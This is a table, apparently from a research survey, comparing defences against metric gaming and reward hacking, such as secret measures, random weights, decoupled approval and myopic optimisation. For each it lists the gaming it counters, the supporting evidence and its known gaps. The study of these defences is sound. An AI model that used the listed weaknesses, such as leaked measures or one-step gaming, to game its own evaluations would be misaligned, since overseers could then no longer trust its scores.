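| Required thresholds | Compensation for a failed minimum | Analogy, and one small training experiment with targets | Strong pressure on readings just below the line |
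| One score for equivalent content | Choice of favourable wording | Proofs and synthetic catalogues | New versions and wrong groupings |
| Manipulability index | None directly, since it only measures the risk | Definitions and simulations | Misses strategies that nobody has tried |
| Secrecy and later choice of measure | Preparation for known indicators | Argument and examples from other fields | Feedback and leaks reveal secrets, and later choices can be arbitrary |
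| Random weights | Adaptation to one set of weights | Argument, calculation, and training with randomly dropped criteria | Average gain from padding may not change |
| More indicators | Neglect of unmeasured qualities | Argument and examples | All indicators may share one weakness |
| Decoupled approval | Tampering that affects all ratings equally | Proof and a simulated 3D world | Errors that depend on the answer |
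| Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval | Preparing a later measurement | Theorem, two language-model tasks and a grid world | One-step gaming, and approval based on results |
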